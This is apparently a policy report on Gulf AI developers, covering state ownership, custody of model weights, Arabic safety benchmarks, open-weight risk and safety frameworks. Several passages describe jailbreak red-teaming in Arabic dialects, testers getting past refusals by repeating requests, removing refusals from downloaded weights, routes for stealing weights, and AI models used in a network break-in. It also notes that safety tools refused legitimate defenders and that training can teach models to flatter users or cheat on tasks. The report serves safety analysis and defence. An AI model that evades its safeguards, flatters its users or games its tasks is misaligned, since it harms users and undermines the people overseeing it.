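No comparable data exist for AI, but American environmental law is a useful precedent because it holds public and private facilities to the same rules. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) assume that a facility complies if compliance costs less than the expected cost of a violation. Public managers face higher compliance costs because they need political support for the money. They also face a lower expected penalty, because regulators find it awkward to punish another part of government and public bodies often win their appeals.

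Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) compared over 3,000 power plants, 1,000 hospitals and 4,200 water utilities. Public power plants and hospitals were 9 per cent more likely than private ones to break clean-air rules, and public violators were 20 per cent less likely to pay a fine. Public water utilities had 14 per cent more health violations than private ones and were 29 per cent more likely to break monitoring rules. In AI, the nearest equivalent to a monitoring violation would be a developer skipping a safety test or not reporting the result.

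Only half of this theory fits the Gulf. Abu Dhabi's developers have plenty of money, so they should be able to pay for safety work more easily than an American town can pay to repair a water plant. Regulators' reluctance to punish is probably stronger in Abu Dhabi, because the regulator and the developer there can have the same chairman, whereas an American regulator and a town waterworks usually belong to different governments.

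However, public ownership doesn't have to mean poor compliance, at least where somebody enforces the rules. *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, Earnhart and Jacobson's study of wastewater, found fewer violations at government-owned facilities outside the municipal system. In most of its results, government-owned facilities also responded more strongly to enforcement than private ones did.

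### Are private laboratories any better?

Gulf and American developers differ less than it seems in the checks on a dangerous release. No American federal law requires a developer to get approval before it releases a model. Management decides, often under pressure from competitors and investors, so Al Bannai's objection to builders who certify their own work applies to OpenAI as much as to TII. However, the private laboratories' critics have more room to act, since they can sue, testify, publish or move to a rival.

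The risk that a government will misuse AI depends more on who can refuse the state than on who pays for the chips. China's best-known developers are mostly private companies, but the state can give them orders that courts are unlikely to block, so the risk is at least as serious there as in the Gulf. South Korea's government pays for SK Telecom's model programme, but it does not combine roles as Gulf governments do, and an opposition, a free press and independent courts can all examine what it gets for the money.

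Gulf investors also own stakes in American laboratories. MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round and had invested in the company several times before, according to Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's second board meeting of 2026* (2026). A minority investor can't order OpenAI to release a model, but any assessment of Sheikh Tahnoon's influence over AI should include MGX's investments as well as G42.

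### Custody of foreign models

The most capable models in the Gulf will be American for some time, and running them there requires a copy of the weights on local machines. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. This risk comes from the Gulf hosting American models, not from building its own. When an Emirati developer publishes its weights, as the Institute of Foundation Models does, anyone can download them, so there is no need to steal them.

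Outsiders could break into the network, or an employee could abuse legitimate access. Somebody could tamper with machines before or after delivery. The host government could demand entry or send in its security service. A customer could misuse the model without stealing anything, by hiding who they are or what they want it for.

| Route | Main protection | Who has to provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in over the network | limits on outgoing data, constant monitoring | cloud operator and model developer |
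| Employee or contractor | few people with access, approval by two people | cloud operator and owner of the site |
| Tampering with equipment | vetted suppliers, inspections, encrypted memory | chip maker, site owner and cloud operator |
| Demand or covert entry by the host state | encryption keys held abroad, agreements between governments | model developer and its home government |
| Customer with a false identity or purpose | identity checks, monitoring of use | whoever sells the access |

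Encryption helps against several of these. The developer sends the weights encrypted and keeps the key in its own country. It releases the key only after the chip supplies cryptographic proof that the machine is running approved software. The chip then decrypts the weights only inside protected memory. This works well against a curious technician, but it is less certain to stop a government laboratory that has the machine to itself for months.

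Limits on outgoing data can slow the theft of model weights because the files are so large. Developers of closed models don't disclose their models' sizes, but Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could carry that in 37 minutes. At 10 megabits per second it would take 26 days, which gives the operator far more time to notice. Text answers are small, so an operator can set fairly tight limits without slowing down customers. These limits don't prevent someone from physically removing a disk that holds the weights.

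Responsibility easily becomes unclear when so many companies are involved. At Stargate UAE, G42 builds and controls the site, OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the computing cluster, and the Emirati state controls the police. OpenAI should bear final responsibility because it can decide not to send its most dangerous models there.

ECFR proposes protecting European customers legally through "data embassies", facilities on Gulf soil under EU jurisdiction. An official seizure would then breach an agreement between governments, which would make it more damaging to the host. The agreement would not stop a secret entry, and European authorities would still need their own people or equipment on site to detect one.

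Most of these risks also exist in the United States, where Chinese intelligence services have strong reasons to target data centres and employees can take bribes. The Gulf differs from an American or typical European site in two ways. The host country's national security adviser chairs the company that builds the facility, and the Iranian strikes have made it more likely that staff will one day have to evacuate quickly and leave the machines behind.

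The Emirati state has strong reasons not to steal model weights, because doing so would risk its supply of American chips and reduce the value of its stake in OpenAI. No theft of weights from a Gulf data centre is publicly known. An individual official or contractor may weigh the risk differently. A stolen frontier model would also help a local developer make up for its shortage of experienced staff, though the developer could hardly publish or advertise the result.

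### Do safeguards hold in Arabic?

Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by training it on examples, most of them in English. The model may refuse less reliably in other languages. Arabic is a hard case because people write formal texts in Modern Standard Arabic but usually speak, and often type, in regional dialects with their own vocabulary and grammar.

*ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) reports the most reassuring results. Native speakers wrote harmful and harmless prompts in standard Arabic and five dialects: Syrian, Egyptian, Algerian, Palestinian and Moroccan. The team gave 500 of the harmful prompts to seven models and used GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, to judge the answers.

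| Model | Developer's country | Unsafe answers out of 500 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | US | 23 | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | US | 10 | 2.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | US | 10 | 2.0% |
| Claude-3-haiku | US | 8 | 1.6% |
| Fanar-v2 | Qatar | 5 | 1.0% |
| Claude-sonnet-4.6 | US | 3 | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | China | 1 | 0.2% |

Fanar, an Arabic model from Qatar, did better than four American models, so local development doesn't seem to have weakened its refusals. But the measured rates of unsafe answers are probably too low for all the models, because the judge tended to miss unsafe answers. It agreed with a human checker on only 77.7 per cent of 242 answers. That leaves about 54 disagreements, almost as many as the 60 answers the judge marked as unsafe among all 3,500.

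*Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (Abed, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results. Its test has 801 prompts in eight harm categories and uses eight strategies for getting around safeguards. Human raters scored answers from seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Fanar and Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, on a four-point scale. Most of the models failed on half of the unsafe prompts, with large gaps in the categories for weapons and illicit substances.

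The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Abed and colleagues tried to defeat the safeguards, whereas Zaghouani and colleagues mostly tested how models respond to harmful requests in ordinary Arabic. The studies also used several different models and different standards for an unsafe answer. Together, the results suggest that current safeguards stop many casual harmful requests in Arabic, but that a determined user can often get past them. That is also true in English, and neither experiment quantifies the difference between the two languages.

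*Jais 2* (2026), which describes the generation before the current Jais models, disputes a 2025 finding by Ashraf and colleagues that language models were significantly more vulnerable in Arabic than in English. That finding was based on a test with about 5,800 prompts. *Jais 2* reports that people checked randomly chosen answers and found that the automated judge had marked many safe ones as unsafe. The Jais team changed one of the judge's questions to correct this. The team has an obvious interest in showing that Arabic models are safe, but its complaint is plausible because Abed and colleagues also found that automated judges performed poorly compared with people.

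Automated judges missed unsafe Arabic answers in one experiment and wrongly flagged safe ones in another. Until these judges improve, a serious test of an Arabic model needs Arabic-speaking raters, and most foreign testing teams will have to hire them.

Dialects complicate matters further. Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *SalamahBench*, tested this more systematically with 8,270 harmful prompts, each in standard Arabic and in Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan versions. Since every version asks for the same thing, any change in the answers should come from the wording. For each model they calculate a "dialect shift":

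dialect shift = average share of unsafe answers in the dialect − average share in standard Arabic

The average gives every harm category equal weight. Suppose a model answers 10 per cent of prompts unsafely in standard Arabic and 16 per cent in Saudi Arabic, a dialect shift of 6 percentage points. If its rate of unsafe answers about weapons rises by 15 points, that category has worsened by 9 points more than the average, and a single overall score would not show this.

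The team compared ALLaM, Fanar, the Arabic model Karnak and Alibaba's Qwen in this way. The models' ranking stayed largely the same across dialects, but the size and direction of the changes differed greatly between models. Good results in standard Arabic did not predict stable results in a dialect. A Google model translated the prompts, and the reported native-speaker check covered only 120 Egyptian translations, so the Saudi results could partly reflect awkward translation into the Saudi dialect.

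The technical remedy looks affordable. Zaghouani and colleagues also tested filters that sort prompts into safe and unsafe. A small model trained on their own Arabic examples scored 0.95 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. General chat models given only a few examples scored between 0.70 and 0.74. One of these, Jais 2, was built for Arabic but did no better than Llama, an American model of the same size. The trained filter's score dropped to 0.85 on Moroccan Arabic, which differs more from the other varieties.

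These failures occur in Arabic wherever the developer is based, so OpenAI has to fix them for its Arabic-speaking users just as TII does. Gulf developers have more reason to care, because more of their users write in Arabic, and they should find it easier to recruit people who can judge Arabic answers.

### Between Washington and Beijing

Gulf governments want to work with both the United States and China on AI. ECFR describes their aim as a "neutral AI hub" where companies from rival countries can operate side by side. Saudi Arabia signed agreements with several Chinese technology companies in September 2025, weeks before its crown prince secured access in Washington to advanced American AI systems. Alibaba opened its second data centre in Dubai that October.

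G42's past ties to Chinese companies explain much of the American suspicion. It worked closely with Huawei, the Chinese technology group, before Peng Xiao announced in December 2023 that it would phase out Chinese hardware to keep its access to American chips. G42 then said that it had aligned itself commercially with American partners since 2022. But according to the AI Now Institute, it bought a stake in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, in March 2023. Owning shares in a company is different from working with it on technology, but the purchase makes G42's claim less credible.

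Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* cites a Financial Times report that American intelligence officials believed G42 had supplied technology that China used to improve its missiles. It also says that G42 promised to sell its Chinese holdings but in practice moved them to another Abu Dhabi investment firm. The document is a partisan attack on President Trump and relies on press reports about intelligence that outsiders cannot inspect. G42 strongly denied earlier accusations about its Chinese ties.

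The same document raises doubts about the American side. Four days before Trump's inauguration, a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay half a billion dollars for 49 per cent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, and Peng Xiao later joined its board. The Democrats list ten later decisions that helped the UAE, including the chip permits. The timing doesn't prove that the investment caused them. ECFR attributes the easing of chip exports to a fear that Beijing would otherwise gain influence in the Gulf, which could explain it without corruption. Still, if Washington is supposed to check whether Abu Dhabi keeps its commitments, a financial tie between the two leaders' families makes that check less convincing to others.

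Konisky and Teodoro's reasoning about compliance helps to show why ties to both powers matter for promises. Let C be the cost of keeping a promise, p the chance that a breach leads to punishment, and L the loss from that punishment. A developer that acts only on self-interest keeps the promise as long as

C < p × L

A second supplier reduces L, the loss G42 would suffer if it were cut off from American chips. If that loss were 100 units and Chinese chips could replace 30 of them, L would fall to 70. A friendly US government that preferred to overlook a breach would reduce p, the chance that a breach is punished. L is probably still large, because Gulf buyers prefer American technology and have built their plans around it. The promise would weaken if Chinese chips became good and plentiful.

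Some of the most useful tests for dangerous knowledge contain sensitive material, and a detailed report on a model's weaknesses is also a guide for attackers. American testers may withhold such material if they fear that an Emirati partner will pass it to China, and Chinese testers may do the same if they fear it will reach the United States. An Emirati institute could then end up with weaker tests than either country uses, and each country might suspect that the institute had adjusted its published results to please the other.

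Published weights remove part of this problem because American and Chinese testers can each download K2 Horizon and examine it. They cannot do that with a closed system inside an Emirati ministry, and they cannot verify from the weights who has access to a data centre.

Among the countries that now train large models, the Gulf states are unusual in depending so much on American chips while keeping open the option of turning to China. Other countries have mixed loyalties too. South Korean chip makers have factories in China, and American companies sell there. But South Korea is a treaty ally of the United States, and few people in Washington expect SK Telecom to align with China. American officials, by contrast, distrust Chinese developers whatever they promise.

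### The case against distinct needs

The strongest objection is that Gulf developers import almost everything, including their safety problems. The first K2 Think started from Alibaba's weights, and the Institute of Foundation Models has a laboratory in Silicon Valley. Abdelnasser and colleagues write that Arabic models largely copy the training procedures of English ones. If a procedure teaches a model to flatter users or cheat on tasks, it will do so in Abu Dhabi too, and a solution developed in London or Beijing should also work there.

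Arabic safety tests are mostly adaptations of existing tests from abroad, with local examples and better raters. SalamahBench, for example, takes its harm categories from ML Commons, an industry consortium, and translates many of its prompts from English collections. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI helped to select the prompts, and the filters used to judge the answers come from American and Chinese companies and from academic researchers.

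This objection is right about the science. A separate research programme on the alignment of Gulf models would waste scarce researchers' time. But a test for dangerous biological knowledge only measures the danger. Someone still has to be independent enough to postpone a launch or keep a model out of a ministry, and a developer can't import that independence along with the software.

### Which needs are specific to the Gulf?

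Any state that backs an AI developer has some conflict of interest in regulating it. The conflict is mild in South Korea and severe in Abu Dhabi, where the same people regulate, invest and build. Private laboratories can also release a dangerous model without outside approval, so that risk is not unique to the Gulf. The Gulf's additional need is for someone who has access to the systems and does not answer to Sheikh Tahnoon.

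Every data centre that holds a frontier model has to protect the weights from theft. The Gulf adds a complication that few other places have, because a data centre there can be in a war zone and on a site built by a company whose chairman is the host country's security chief. A company that sends weights to the Gulf has to deal with this even if the Gulf never trains a frontier model of its own.

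Weak safeguards in Arabic are a general problem that American and Chinese developers share with Gulf developers. Moroccans, who live far from the Gulf, may be among the least protected users.

The only thing specific to Gulf developers, at least among today's developers, is their position between the United States and China. That position makes an Emirati or Saudi promise less credible without verification, and it makes the US and Chinese governments, which are best able to verify the promise, reluctant to share their methods. It doesn't make any model more dangerous.

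## How much risk does an open model add when it trails the frontier?

K2 Horizon probably added very little to the risk of misuse, because people could already download stronger models when it came out. This reasoning applies only to models that trail other open models. Most newcomers publish their weights, so the danger of a release depends heavily on what else is available for download at the time.

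### What publishing the weights changes

A company that keeps its model's weights private can respond to misuse after launch by monitoring requests, screening them with automatic filters, banning users, repairing a broken safeguard or withdrawing the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this to the copies on other people's machines. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, regards the resulting risk as permanent for models with dangerous abilities.

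Before release, the developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can often train the refusals away. Many users wouldn't need to retrain the model. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks in AISI's hacking tests, and the testers got past this by repeating the request a few times. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, and CAISI (2026) reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

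Open weights also have advantages. A hospital can run the model without sending patient records to anyone, and the developer can't change or discontinue the hospital's copy. Some safety research is impossible without access to the weights.

### What K2 Horizon added

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people could already do with the models and tools available. A model can be quite useful to a criminal and still have a marginal risk near zero, if the criminal already had something as good. For a given dangerous capability, a rough formula is:

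marginal harm ≈ h × t

Here h is the extra harm attackers can do each month once they have the capability without safeguards, and t is how many months sooner the release gives it to them. If an equally capable open model is already out, t is zero. The formula leaves out cost and convenience, which need to be assessed separately.

When the Institute of Foundation Models released K2 Horizon on 3 September 2026, DeepSeek V4-Pro had been available since April, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 since June and Kimi K3 since July. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. The institute published scores for its flagship and GLM-5.2 on 17 tests, and GLM-5.2 scored higher on 14. On the two tests closest to hacking, GLM-5.2 scored 77.9 per cent to the flagship's 70.2 per cent in command-line work, and 46.7 per cent to 42.6 per cent in software engineering.

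None of those tests directly measures hacking ability or dangerous biological knowledge, so the comparison relies on general ability, which is a weaker basis for biology than for hacking. Still, K2 Horizon also trailed on graduate-level science questions, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it used for comparison. Someone looking for such answers could already use GLM-5.2, which was permissive and probably better informed than K2 Horizon.

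K2 Horizon might still have made misuse cheaper or easier. Its flagship model has half as many parameters as GLM-5.2 and uses 23 billion at a time instead of 40 billion, so it should cost less to run. But cheap open models already existed. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and about $85 with the closed Claude models it used as a baseline.

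The small K2 Horizon models are a harder case. According to MBZUAI, the 7-billion-parameter version is the best model under 10 billion parameters and can run on a phone. If so, its release gave a more capable model to people who need to work offline on a cheap device. A serious attacker can instead rent a server and run GLM-5.2, a larger and stronger model, so the added risk is probably small, but it isn't zero.

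Full openness helps malicious users a little more than open weights alone. IFM's *K2-Horizon-7B-GGUF* lists versions of the model from before the final stage of training, when developers usually teach refusals. An attacker who started from one of these would not have to remove the refusals, though doing so is seldom difficult. The published data and code are more useful to organisations that want to train their own models, and few criminals have the computing power to do that.

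Researchers get more out of the same material. They can compare checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, to find when it acquired a capability or an unwanted behaviour. They can then search the training data for possible causes, or test a suspected cause by changing the data and retraining a small model. The six K2 Horizon models share most of their design and training method, so researchers can also see how a behaviour changes with model size.

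The benefits of an open model, like its risks, should be measured against what was already available. The institute had already described its earlier *K2-V2* (2025) as "360-open", so researchers could study a model of this kind before K2 Horizon. K2 Horizon gives them newer models in more sizes. The research benefit was clearest for the small models, because the flagship's checkpoints, data and training code had been promised but not released at launch.

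### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were four months behind the best closed ones in general ability. It used an index that combines many public tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model.

Test scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated the index many times with randomly resampled results. It used a generous standard, counting an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it was released on 20 April, below the 153.5 scored by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November. By the stricter standard,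 Kimi was at least five months behind.

Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers optimise more for the public tests. The leading closed laboratories also keep some of their best models unreleased. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. However, private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting can lower the scores and exaggerate the gap.

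AISI tested only hacking ability. In July 2026 it published results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so their real lag may be slightly shorter.

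| Measured by | Ability | Open models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | general | best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | general | best available, January to May 2026 | 4 (6 by the stricter standard) |
| AISI | hacking | released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* | hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

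AISI's figures suggest that the gap in hacking ability between open models and the frontier narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, but Epoch's October figure is back near the top of AISI's range. The two organisations use different tests, so the gap may not have actually widened again.

Some models' hacking ability may lag behind their general ability because they were distilled, meaning trained on the answers of a stronger model. The American science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so the copied answers would contain little about hacking. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and Epoch's stricter estimate of a six-month lag in general ability leaves little difference between the two lags to explain.

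### A worked example: attacking a company network

"The Last Ones" is AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

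AISI's range of four to seven months gives the expected dates for an open model:

7 April + 4 months = 7 August 2026

7 April + 7 months = 7 November 2026

An open model should therefore have first finished the simulation between August and November. But AISI cautioned that its lag figures did not predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump that closed models made in April.

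The open model Kimi K3 finished the simulation in 1 of 10 attempts, according to results that AISI and CAISI published on 23 July. Forkast reports that Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, eleven days before the start of the period in which an open model was expected to finish it.

Kimi K3 succeeded once, but its average of 17 steps was much closer to the 16 that AISI had reported for Claude Opus 4.6 than to Mythos Preview's average. Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February, so the lag in average progress was nearly six months. Kimi K3 also failed to gain full control of the target in any of 41 tests of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, whereas the best American models did so in 20 on average.

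Ten attempts are also too few to measure reliability. A model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time would have a 15 per cent chance of succeeding at most once in ten attempts. If Kimi K3's true rate is 10 per cent and the attempts are independent, an attacker would need 29 of them for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. That is feasible in a simulation like "The Last Ones", which has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, but in a real network the early failures might alert the defenders. AISI and CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network.

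A different kind of test had produced stronger evidence by late October. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to develop and required one click from the victim. This task differs from the network simulation, so the result can't confirm the same forecast, but it shows an open model producing usable attacks within seven months of Mythos Preview.

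### The dispute over limits

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, the day Kimi K3's weights came out. The alliance promotes open models and tools for cyber defence. G42, SK Telecom, Mistral and Reflection joined. The National reported that G42's Peng Xiao called open frontier models essential alongside closed ones and emphasised "security, trust and sovereign control".

The alliance's main example is an attack that month on Hugging Face, the website where many developers publish their models. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, closed AI tools refused to help because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, analysed more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions and contained the attack, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI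 Alliance*.

Nvidia concedes that people can misuse open models and remove their safeguards, but argues that closed models carry similar risks. It wants regulators to treat open models as defensive assets and opposes blanket restrictions because they would leave defenders dependent on a few suppliers. Many technology companies agree at least in part. Microsoft, Meta and Palantir signed an industry letter supporting open weights, and Google and OpenAI joined later. Anthropic had not signed when Axios published *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Commercial interests probably play some part on both sides, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

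The Hugging Face case is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a capable model on their own machines, but weaker evidence that everyone should be able to download the most dangerous model available. A closed developer could give vetted security teams a less restricted version of its model, though they would need that access before an attack began.

People who favour limits doubt that defenders and attackers benefit equally. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can help to stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk, calls that overstated, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" and that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a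 week but a hospital cannot. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that security researchers worried in June that GLM-5.2's low price would put advanced hacking within reach of many more people.

Papadatos has the stronger argument about the first open model to reach a dangerous capability. Until that model is released, defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses while most attackers have only weaker models or models with safeguards. Nobody can restore that advantage after the release. Nvidia has the stronger argument about open models that trail others, because a ban on K2 Horizon would have deprived researchers of something useful and still left attackers with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

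### When the answer reverses

If a newcomer's open model led all other open models in a dangerous capability, t in the formula would no longer be zero. Suppose a closed model first shows such a capability in January and the other open developers would reach it in July. If an Emirati institute publishes an equally capable model in March, attackers get the capability four months sooner, and defenders have two months to prepare instead of six.

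The risk an open model adds depends on whether it leads other open models in a dangerous capability, which general scores may not show. A model could score below Moonshot's on a broad index and still be the best open model for designing a pathogen, perhaps because its developer trained it heavily on biology. A developer relying on the marginal-risk argument would therefore have to test its model for that capability and compare the results with those of existing open models.

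A newcomer could also take the lead if the current leaders stop releasing open models. Alibaba already keeps Qwen4-Max closed, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with outside security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Nobody can recall the Chinese models already released, so K2 Horizon itself will never become the strongest open model. But if the Chinese companies released no open models after Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to K2 Horizon would only have to beat that model. G42's authorised chips provide enough computation for that. With no other open developer about to catch up, t could be years.

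## What safety practices have developers outside the West adopted?

G42's published safety policy is one of the better ones in the industry. In February 2025 it released a frontier safety framework, a set of rules for testing its models for severe risks and acting on the results. Most newcomers have nothing comparable. MBZUAI, which makes the Gulf's strongest model, had not signed the international commitments behind G42's framework by December 2025, and neither had Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba. The leading American laboratories have published more than anyone else, but several have since weakened their promises. For nearly all these companies, there is much less public evidence of what they do than of what they have promised.

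### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government emphasised that the signatories came from China and the Middle East as well as the United States. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI policies, reproduces the text. Each signatory promises to:

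- assess the risks of a frontier model before release and, where appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how it chose them;
- decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold, including not developing or releasing the model at all if no safeguard is good enough;
- assign people and resources to this work;
- report publicly on its progress and explain what part outsiders play.

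The companies also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. All of these commitments are voluntary, and companies face no penalty for breaking them.

The definition of a frontier model weakens the commitments further. They apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a developer that trails the leaders has promised nothing about its current models. The commitments would probably not cover an open model that ranked low overall but was the best available for designing a pathogen.

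Under the commitments, companies should also seek advice on their thresholds from their home governments, where appropriate. This is a weaker outside check when the government funds or owns the developer.

Four more companies signed later, and seven of the 20 signatories were outside the West. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, recorded in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* which companies had published a framework by December 2025.

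| Signatory | Country | Framework by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | UAE | yes |
| Technology Innovation Institute | UAE | no |
| Naver, an internet company | South Korea | yes |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | only for AI on its devices |
| Zhipu, now Z.ai | China | no |
| MiniMax | China | no |
| 01.AI | China | no |

Ten of the 13 Western signatories had published a framework, compared with two of the seven others. If location made no difference, a gap at least this wide in the West's favour would occur by chance about one time in twenty. This suggests that location may matter, but these companies chose to sign and are not a random sample. Mistral and the American start-up Inflection had not published a framework, and IBM had only summarised its existing practices.

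TII has a partial excuse, because it has turned to smaller models that are far from the frontier. But it signed a promise with a deadline, and ten months after that deadline METR still listed it among the companies without a framework.

The law now gives the largest developers another reason to publish safety frameworks. California can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The European Union also requires frameworks from companies that follow its code of practice for the riskiest general-purpose models. California's law applies from 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, and the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP. K2 Horizon probably took about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so neither law is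 likely to require a framework for it.

### G42's framework

G42 published its framework on 6 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. The framework initially covers two dangers, biological weapons and cyberattacks. In its summary, G42 lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as possible later additions, but in its press release the company announced that the thresholds would also assess "autonomous decision-making risks" (G42, 2025).

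A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes G42's two thresholds. A model reaches the biological threshold if it could enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or if it helps design new weapons that could do substantially more damage. This threshold is fairly close to Anthropic's at the time, which concerned people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree.

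G42's cyber threshold is vaguer. A model reaches it if it automates powerful attacks on secured or unsecured targets in a way that could cause critical damage. If G42 had to classify Kimi K3, the Chinese model that completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, two reviewers could apply this rule honestly and disagree. One could argue that the model had automated a powerful attack on an unsecured target. The other could reply that one success in ten, with nobody defending the network, would not cause critical damage.

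Numbers would make safety thresholds clearer. For example, the cyber threshold of the American start-up Magic includes a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws. That cut is hard to measure, but reviewers who disagreed about whether a model had reached the threshold would at least be applying the same standard.

G42 responds to rising risk with four levels of safeguards on a model's use and four levels of protection for its weights.

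| Level | Safeguards on use | Protection of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | basic safeguards | no special protection; open release possible |
| 2 | live monitoring, prompt filters, detection of unusual behaviour | restricted access, simulated attacks |
| 3 | adversarial testing, phased release | encryption, access that needs several people's approval |
| 4 | maximum safeguards | maximum protection |

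For a developer that publishes weights, the step from level 1 to level 2 matters most. Monitoring and filtering don't work on downloaded copies, so a model that needs level 2 safeguards can't be open-weight. G42's framework therefore limits which models the company can release openly, if the company follows it, though G42 doesn't present it that way. Inception and its successor have helped develop and openly release the Jais models, which is consistent with the framework only if G42 judges that the models have minimal dangerous capabilities.

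G42's higher security levels are harder to tell apart. In METR's excerpts, G42 describes level 3 as strong enough to resist determined, state-supported attempts to steal the model's weights, and describes level 4 in almost the same words.

G42 says it will add safeguards, change a model's behaviour or limit its release if the model gets close to a capability threshold. According to METR, G42's policy also sets conditions for halting both release and development. METR checked the twelve published policies for nine elements, including capability thresholds, protection of model weights and halting conditions. G42's policy is one of six with all nine, along with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Naver's has five. It includes conditions for halting a release, but not capability thresholds or measures to protect model weights.

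G42 set up a Frontier AI Governance Board to check that its models comply and to handle incidents. The press release names four members, all from inside the company: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of technology risk, the general counsel and the head of responsible AI. The board's leader, Andrew Jackson, was also chief executive of Inception, the G42 unit behind Jais, so he would have had to judge models his own staff had built.

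The board's weakness makes the outside checks G42 promised more important. The company committed to an annual external review and to publishing a transparency report with its main safety findings and risk assessments. If the reviewers are independent and can see the unpublished test results, they could make up for much of that weakness.

### How good is the policy?

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion is scored from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on how fully and firmly the company commits to it, so a company that says it "may consider" a measure scores lower than one that promises to carry it out.

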